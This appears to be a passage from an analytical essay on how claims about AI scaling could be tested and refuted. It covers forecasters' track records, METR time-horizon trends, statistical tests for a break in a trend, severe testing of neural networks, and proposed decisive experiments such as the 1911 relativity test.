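By 2025 he was presenting the essay mainly as a denial of the sufficiency claim, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence. The 2022 text supports this reading, since it argued that deep learning was only a small part of what trustworthy AI would need. But it also suggested that returns were already diminishing, and GPT-4 is strong evidence against that. Denying sufficiency is much safer, because it is compatible with huge advances that stop short of general intelligence.

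### Gwern's two-year predictions

In 2022, Gwern made predictions for the following two years and later added marks in brackets. One prediction, mentioned earlier, was that the largest vision models would resist adversarial attacks. The table lists some of the others.

| Prediction | Gwern's later mark |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | The "most important wrong prediction" |
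| Neural networks will take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |
| A successor to DeepMind's Gato, one model trained on many kinds of task, may generalise remarkably well | Unknown, because DeepMind dropped the research |
| Continual learning will come naturally when models train online | Supported by research, but not yet used in practice |
| At least one development will take everyone by surprise | ChatGPT |

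The worst miss was about how companies would behave, so it isn't evidence about loss or ability. Gwern excuses it by saying that nobody could have predicted the panic ChatGPT caused among large companies. That is a reason to have given the prediction a lower probability, but Gwern gave no probabilities. ChatGPT, which caused this miss, also counts as the surprise that Gwern's last prediction promised. But almost any two years in AI would have contained a surprise, so that prediction deserves little credit.

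Gwern suggested that the surprise might come in mathematics, because automated theorem proving looked close to a sudden improvement. Anyone scoring this forecast in mid-2024 would probably have called it a miss. The breakthroughs came in 2026, so the idea was right but the two-year window was too short.

Two of the five outcomes are not evidence for or against scaling, because nobody ran the experiment at full size.

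### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

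| Date | Change in the forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | A new model that assumes less help from AI before that point |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
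| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

At the automated coder milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up the AI. At the superhuman AI researcher milestone, it would rather have only AIs on its research staff than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

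*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the delay in December came mostly from a change in the group's own assumptions. Two months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.

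Grading by pace is a sensible way to separate a wrong schedule from a wrong theory, but it is lenient. Reporting a pace of 65% assumes that the world is following the scenario, only more slowly than expected, and any progress at all gives a pace above zero. A real test of the theory would be whether AI research speeds up when AI takes over the coding, as the scenario predicts.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the shorter April forecasts. The forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The lower requirement is harder to check than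 the faster doubling time, because nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs.

When asked in a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* what would next change their forecast, one of the forecasters named an obvious acceleration in METR's trend and solid studies of "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift their favourite basis for forecasting. METR's November study estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress as a whole, rather than coding uplift specifically. It was still close to what the group had asked for, so they can't fairly be accused of picking a convenient result afterwards.

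In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. The result was an anomaly for their model, and they examined several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. They still gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

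How badly the model failed depends on the measurement. METR put the total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24. According to Zvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so a result at the bottom of METR's range would hardly have surprised Greenblatt. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) still calls the study the most influential new evidence for short forecasts.

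Forecasters can reasonably revise a forecast up and later down, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to be at 70% next month should say 70% now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes roughly this complaint about the November revisions, which he thinks were predictable. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster internal progress for months, and in September Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In Zvi's view, people who changed their minds in November were mostly making up for not having done so earlier.

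### Patel, Erdil and the step beyond research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of METR's study, the companies' figures on their own use of AI and, above all, developments in mathematics. One of the companies, Anthropic, reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

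Patel had identified part of this evidence in advance. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why language models, with all their knowledge, could not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. They now do so in mathematics, and an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. But Patel had also argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities that people use at work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that view and does not think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He changed his forecast because he came to think that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence on well-defined problems, and that models could therefore automate it before they gain those learning abilities. This is an argument about a new route to superintelligence, and it requires separate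 evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step in such forecasts, that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. People with longer forecasts mostly doubt this step because collecting data outside AI research may be slow. METR's study of whether AI speeds up AI research has no bearing on it. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* adds that others interpret the acceleration as a single jump, or as the result of companies training for the tests.

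Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, has one of these longer forecasts. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even a clear outcome would only partly settle their dispute. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, someone who had trusted them equally would end up 71% confident in Kokotajlo if the explosion happened before 2029 (odds of 2.5 to 1), or 62% confident in Erdil if it didn't (1.6 to 1).

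Erdil also made predictions that people can check sooner. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the sales platform Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, the success of these predictions would not favour Erdil over him, while their failure would count against both forecasters, and more strongly against Kokotajlo.

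### Testing for a break in a trend

A trend gives a forecaster many data points instead of one date. METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the enlarged task set from January 2026, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This figure lies between the estimates of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone.

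Forecasters disagreed about the change while it was happening. Greenblatt had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the failed forecast had been roughly half a year too early.

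To test for a break, one plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so that steady doubling gives a straight line. One then compares a single line with two lines of different slopes that meet at some date. The two lines always fit at least as well, even if nothing has changed, because they have two more adjustable numbers: the second slope and the date of the break. Statisticians therefore charge a price for each extra number. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, prefers the model with the lower value of

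n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of adjustable constants. With 16 models, two extra constants add 2 × ln(16), or 5.5, to the score. The break is worth adding only if it cuts the squared errors by more than 29%.

A stricter method tests the curves on data that were not used to fit them. Epoch AI used this method in its April 2026 study of four measures, comparing eight curves that ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on models from the following months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The main score was the error within six months.

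Progress had accelerated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best on all three. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML was the exception, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

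The three positive results are not independent, because the measures cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Several accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Epoch AI can therefore say that progress sped up but not which curve it will follow, and a straight line and a hyperbola give very different forecasts for 2030.

The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the change in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning and inference compute were increasing around the same time, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects. The explanation also depends on the choice of data. Zvi notes that a jump with Claude Mythos could explain the whole change at Anthropic only if one leaves out the company's internal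 models.

### Is faster progress an anomaly too?

If someone claims that horizons double every seven months, a doubling time of 3.5 months refutes the claim just as one of 14 months would. Enthusiasts seldom treat faster doubling as a refutation, because they usually mean the weaker claim that horizons double in seven months *or less*. That claim was not refuted, but it gives only the latest date by which a model will be able to do a month's work, so people who hold it can't also use the seven-month line to predict when that will happen.

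Faster progress can also count against an explanation of the trend. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons did. This match suggested that compute set the pace. Horizons then began to grow tenfold a year without a matching rise in the growth of compute costs, and the essay concludes that ability depends less on compute than people had believed. This is an anomaly for the view that more compute explains nearly all progress.

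The acceleration is a more serious anomaly for sceptics who expected the wall soon, because they were wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. They can reply that the acceleration came from new methods and appears mainly in programming and mathematics. Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI give that reply some support.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and companies could no longer multiply it cheaply. Overall progress at Anthropic has sped up instead, but METR's chart can't settle whether growth has slowed. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the fast trend implies a horizon of about 87 hours by December and the old seven-month trend implies about 32. Both are well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

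## What would make an anomaly decisive

METR's tasks are now too short to show whether the growth of time horizons has slowed. Passing a test gives a claim almost no support if the test could not have detected a failure. Deborah Mayo, who also insisted that scientists test auxiliary assumptions separately, bases her account of evidence on this principle.

### Severe tests

In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Error Statistics, 2026), Mayo restates the basic rule that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. A test's severity depends on what it could have detected, which people can assess together even if they disagree about the claim. The rule also applies to failures, so a failed benchmark supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would very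 probably have passed.

*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers who compare neural networks with human minds seldom meet this standard. A network with millions of parameters can solve a task in many ways, so matching human accuracy is weak evidence that it works as people do. In one experiment that Mayo describes, people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangement. The researchers then kept the parts but changed the arrangement, for example by moving a part from above another to below it. People changed their answers, but the networks did not. They had apparently learned to recognise the parts, which only the test with changed arrangements could have revealed.

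In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers adds the case of Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in *Nature*. Centaur predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers's group changed the test materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. The journal eLife objected that the criticism depended on one result that could change with different training. Bowers answered that another model might do better, but the published one does not. The digit test is strong evidence against Centaur as a model of human memory. To refute the broader claim that some neural network could model human memory, Bowers would have to show that the failure persists under different training.

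*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used a similar design on reasoning models. The researchers put trivial flaws into the reasoning of solved mathematics problems but kept the correct final answers. Models that are very good at producing reasoning often accepted the flawed solutions. A benchmark that marks only final answers could not have revealed this weakness.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

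In January 2026 the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argued that many claims about AI reasoning and discovery do not meet Popper's requirement at all. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, gives four reasons:

- Outsiders cannot search a model's training data, so they cannot tell whether a "discovery" was already there in other words or another language.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
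- Reports usually leave out the conversation with the model, which hides how much the scientists contributed.
- Researchers rarely report failed attempts, or estimate what they could have achieved without AI.

In the revised version of *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) asks for four things to be public whenever someone credits an AI system with a discovery: the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model itself, and a complete log of prompts and responses. Mossel considers the log the easiest to provide and the data the most important. IBM already publishes everything but the log for its Granite models. Mossel also cites cases where closer examination weakened a claim. DeepMind's GNoME, for example, was credited with 2.2 million new crystal structures, but specialists later found that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

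Mossel's proposals are good, but the appeal to Popper goes too far. The claim "the model found this proof itself" is falsifiable, because finding an earlier copy of the proof in the training data would refute it, but secrecy prevents outsiders from testing it severely. This matters more for an obscure lemma, which may well have appeared somewhere before, than for a famous problem, whose complete solution is much less likely to have gone unnoticed in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt that May.

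Mossel also suggests comparing how well models answer questions about old and newly derived knowledge. Researchers could do this without waiting for companies to release their data.

### Conditions for a decisive failure

A failed test should count heavily against a scaling claim when:

- someone fixed the prediction in advance
- someone checked the auxiliary assumptions separately
- the testers made a strong attempt at elicitation
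- the failure recurs across developers and scales
- a rival theory predicted the failure.

An advance prediction prevents either side from picking the test after seeing the results. It should specify the passing score, the number of attempts, the deadline and the judge. Alexander's bet on image composition specified all four, but people still disagreed about whether a bell in one of the images looked like a globe.

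Physics benchmarks show why the assumptions need checking. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that such benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Most of the rest came from bad questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were their own. The model had solved 49. Checking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score, so auditors should also check a sample of those marked right.

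The simplest way to handle elicitation is to let the theory's defenders do it. They would choose the prompts, tools and extra training within an agreed budget, and could not blame the prompt for a failure afterwards.

An anomaly that recurs in several developers' models is less likely to come from a botched training run. If each of three developers had an independent 20% chance of botching its run, all three would do so less than 1% of the time, though the true figure would be higher because developers use similar data and methods. If larger models fail less often, the failure may be temporary. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a commentary on the work of Bowers and colleagues, reports the opposite trend for vision: networks have relied on less human-like strategies as they have become larger and more accurate. The commentary proposes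 better data and learning algorithms, so its result counts against increasing size as the solution but leaves open whether neural networks can model human vision.

### Does there have to be a rival?

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that a problem no theory has solved counts little against any of them. It becomes an anomaly for one theory when a rival solves it. Descartes's theory, in which whirling matter carries the planets along, explained why they all circle the sun in the same direction. Newton's laws allowed either direction. By Laudan's definition, the planets' shared direction was an anomaly for Newton, although it did not contradict his laws. Adversarial examples, by contrast, would be an unsolved problem for everyone in AI until someone builds a system that resists them.

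People often reject a claim without having another to replace it. If patients who take a drug do no better than patients who take a placebo in a large and careful trial, doctors stop believing that the drug works, even if they have nothing else to prescribe. Likewise, if loss failed to fall over a thousandfold increase in compute at two companies, and the usual alternative explanations had been ruled out, a forecast that it would keep falling would be false whether or not anyone knew a better way to train models.

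A definite claim can therefore be refuted without a rival system. A rival that passes the same test still helps, because it shows that the task was possible, the scoring worked and the time limit was long enough, so defenders can't blame the failure on any of these. Human success on the test shows much the same, although it doesn't tell engineers what to build. If a claim is vague or has no deadline, its defenders may give it up only when a rival succeeds.

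### A test for each claim

| Claim | Test | Result against the claim | Escape route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-scaling | Two developers each train a series of models over a thousandfold range of compute | Reducible loss falls by less than 10% in both series | "The models had reached the irreducible loss" |
| Capability-scaling | Four pretrained models that differ only in compute get the same post-training and 200 hidden tasks | The model with the lowest loss solves no more tasks than the one with the highest | "The ability is there but needs more post-training" |
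| Trend | Testers track 80% time horizons for two years against a stated doubling time of four to eight months | Horizons grow less than 8-fold or more than 64-fold | "We meant at least that fast" |
| Sufficiency | Three developers apply a fixed list of methods, with up to 100 times today's compute, to skills that people learn in 50 hours | Success rates stay near zero over the whole range | "The next model will do it", or a new method added to the list |

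The loss test uses the conditions set out earlier for a plateau. A fall in loss of less than 10% would be a clear failure, since even a slow power law predicts a fall of 29%.

In the capability test, the developer would have to agree beforehand that the post-training is good enough. Using four models instead of two also makes a success more informative, because if loss made no difference, their scores would fall in the predicted order only one time in 24.

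The trend test needs longer tasks. If the 80% horizon started at three hours, the forecast would put it between 24 and 192 hours two years later. Fifty tasks averaging 100 hours, with three people attempting each, would take 15,000 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million, a small sum for an AI company but a large one for many outside evaluators.

The sufficiency test measures learning from little experience, an ability that critics often say scaling lacks. Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, with Waymo's driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. The test should use new skills, such as running a simulated machine with unfamiliar controls, to avoid measuring old knowledge. People and models would get the same 50 hours of practice. If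 the models failed, the result would refute sufficiency only up to the chosen limit on compute.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more famous test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it could, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years.

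The terms of the test vary between accounts. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a cutoff of 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. The cutoff matters a great deal because a model trained on text up to 1911 could read Einstein's own early work on general relativity. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, which became a foundation of the general theory.

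It is also doubtful that the test measures general intelligence. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that passing would show superintelligence. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Passing also would not satisfy the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January 2026, quoted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). That definition requires every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new genre of art, and Hassabis added physical skill.

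At present, a failure would show very little. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected English text from 1700 to 1913 and had about 54 billion tokens left after cleaning. Only 70 million of those came from their collection of Royal Society papers. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on nearly 280 times as much text as the whole cleaned collection. If the corrected Chinchilla formula held for old books, even an infinitely large model trained on one pass through the 54 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.06, which is worse than the 2.00 the formula gives for Gopher, a 2021 model.

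The results are correspondingly weak. Luo and colleagues' model has 7.24 billion parameters and scored 43% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, scored 77%. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes an even smaller model, with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, reports that the Machina Mirabilis project tried and failed to get a model with early twentieth-century knowledge to discover relativity and quantum physics. The article concludes that AI still cannot overturn old paradigms. But a believer in scaling would also expect models this small to fail, so their failure is little evidence for either side.

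A failure would be stronger evidence against the scaling hypothesis if the model had first passed a university physics exam from 1911, because passing would show that it understood the physics it was supposed to replace.

A success would be much more impressive, provided no later knowledge had leaked to the model. Old books often carry later additions, such as library stamps and editors' notes, and post-training with the help of modern models can bring in modern ideas. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, yet Luo and colleagues note that it correctly named the American president of 1936. The experimenters know the answer and can also leak it through their prompts. Mentioning curved geometry gives away much of it, so they would have to publish every prompt and failed attempt, as Mossel recommends.

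A clean success would refute the claim that language models cannot make such a leap. It would also support the sufficiency claim if the developers had used only methods on the agreed list. The 1911 test is therefore better suited to refuting sceptics than to refuting the scaling hypothesis.

### What the rival programmes predict

Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, makes the sceptical prediction directly in *LLMs can't jump*. The paper distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and abduction, which invents explanations. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave them Einstein's assumptions. But Zahavy argues that they cannot invent those assumptions. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data before 1915, so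 a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Zahavy expects progress from world models, which simulate physical situations, because Einstein reached his assumptions through thought experiments.

The scaling claims do not imply this limit, so it is a real rival prediction. But the argument has a gap, because Zahavy concedes that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. Such a contradiction would show that something is wrong even when the measurements fit. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy thinks models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does, but cannot invent a cause for which no linguistic template exists. This prediction needs a firmer boundary, because if a model did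 invent such a cause, a defender of the prediction could always find some old text and call it the template. No world model has invented a theory like Einstein's either, so for now Laudan would call this an unsolved problem for both programmes.

LeCun's programme makes a prediction that can be tested sooner. His architecture, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. If LeCun is right, such systems should learn new skills from much less experience than language models need, and the 50-hour test would show whether they do. A fair comparison would give both systems the same compute. Google DeepMind is also planning very large world models, and if one succeeded mainly because of its size, both camps would claim the result as support for their view.

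The neurosymbolic programme that Marcus favours now makes a less distinctive prediction than it once did. In 2022 Marcus pointed to a test of whether models understand implied meaning, for example that "I wore gloves" means "no" when someone asks whether you left fingerprints. The best model scored 80.6%, and Marcus suggested that levelling off at about 80% on even one task this important might be "game over for scaling". He named a task and a score, which is unusually helpful, but no model size or date. Anyone can now give the same questions to current models and to people.

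Marcus also expects hybrids to succeed where networks alone fail. Koplow and colleagues' results fit this well, since the models needed code to handle long formulas. But companies that believe in scaling already give their models code interpreters. To separate the programmes, Marcus would have to name a task that models with interpreters will keep failing and that a system with an explicit model of the world will pass.

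### What would refute "scaling has hit a wall"

Sceptics have sometimes made clear predictions. In *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, Meyer (2018) declared AI falsified and predicted that more and more of the best chess players could beat computers. Chess programs have instead moved further ahead. Marcus's 2026 forecast that AGI will not arrive this decade can also be refuted, and he accepts Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI from January. But AI could improve enormously by 2030 without meeting that definition, so the forecast does not test whether scaling has hit a wall.

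A testable version of the claim would be that ten times more pretraining compute, with the same training methods and sources of data, no longer brings useful gains. Two developers would each run the capability test on a smaller and a larger model, with the same tools for both. The claim would be false if, for both developers, the larger model's loss fell as forecast and it solved at least 20 more tasks than the smaller one. Sceptics could not attribute this result to better tools or new reinforcement learning, because both models would have the same tools and the same reinforcement learning.

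Some sceptics mean that further scaling costs too much, and they should name a price. If they say that nobody will get those 20 extra tasks for less than $10 billion, a cheaper run that gets them would refute that claim.

### Who would run the tests

A series of models that ended at the largest scale anyone can afford would be extremely expensive, but researchers can start with a smaller series. If each model uses ten times the compute of the one before, all the smaller models together use only about 11% as much compute as the largest, so the cost depends mostly on where the series ends. A government or a large company could afford a series that ends at a hundredth of the frontier's compute. That series would provide little evidence about a limit that appears only at the frontier. To test for such a limit, a company would have to do a full-sized training run with old methods and would end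 up with a model it had no reason to sell.

Few companies can train at that scale, and none wants to give its methods to competitors. Publishing all the training data, as Mossel asks, could also expose a company to copyright claims. An independent auditor could instead search the data privately and report whether it contains a close match to a claimed discovery. Companies could deposit sealed forecasts of loss and benchmark scores with the auditor before each large training run. If the auditor published the wrong forecasts as well as the right ones, outsiders would learn how often the forecasts were right without seeing the methods.

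Developers have an interest in good results because investors pay for the next training run. Their critics have interests too. LeCun has a company to build, and Marcus has spent years warning about the limits of deep learning. Academic journals do not necessarily correct for this. Bowers and colleagues found that some reviewers and editors wanted "solutions", meaning models that resemble people, and did not consider a demonstrated failure enough. Bowers says that leading AI conferences three times rejected a set of tests designed to expose such failures, and that one reviewer complained that it remained unclear how to improve the models. Journals could reduce the problem by accepting a study based on its design, before anyone knows whether the model will pass.
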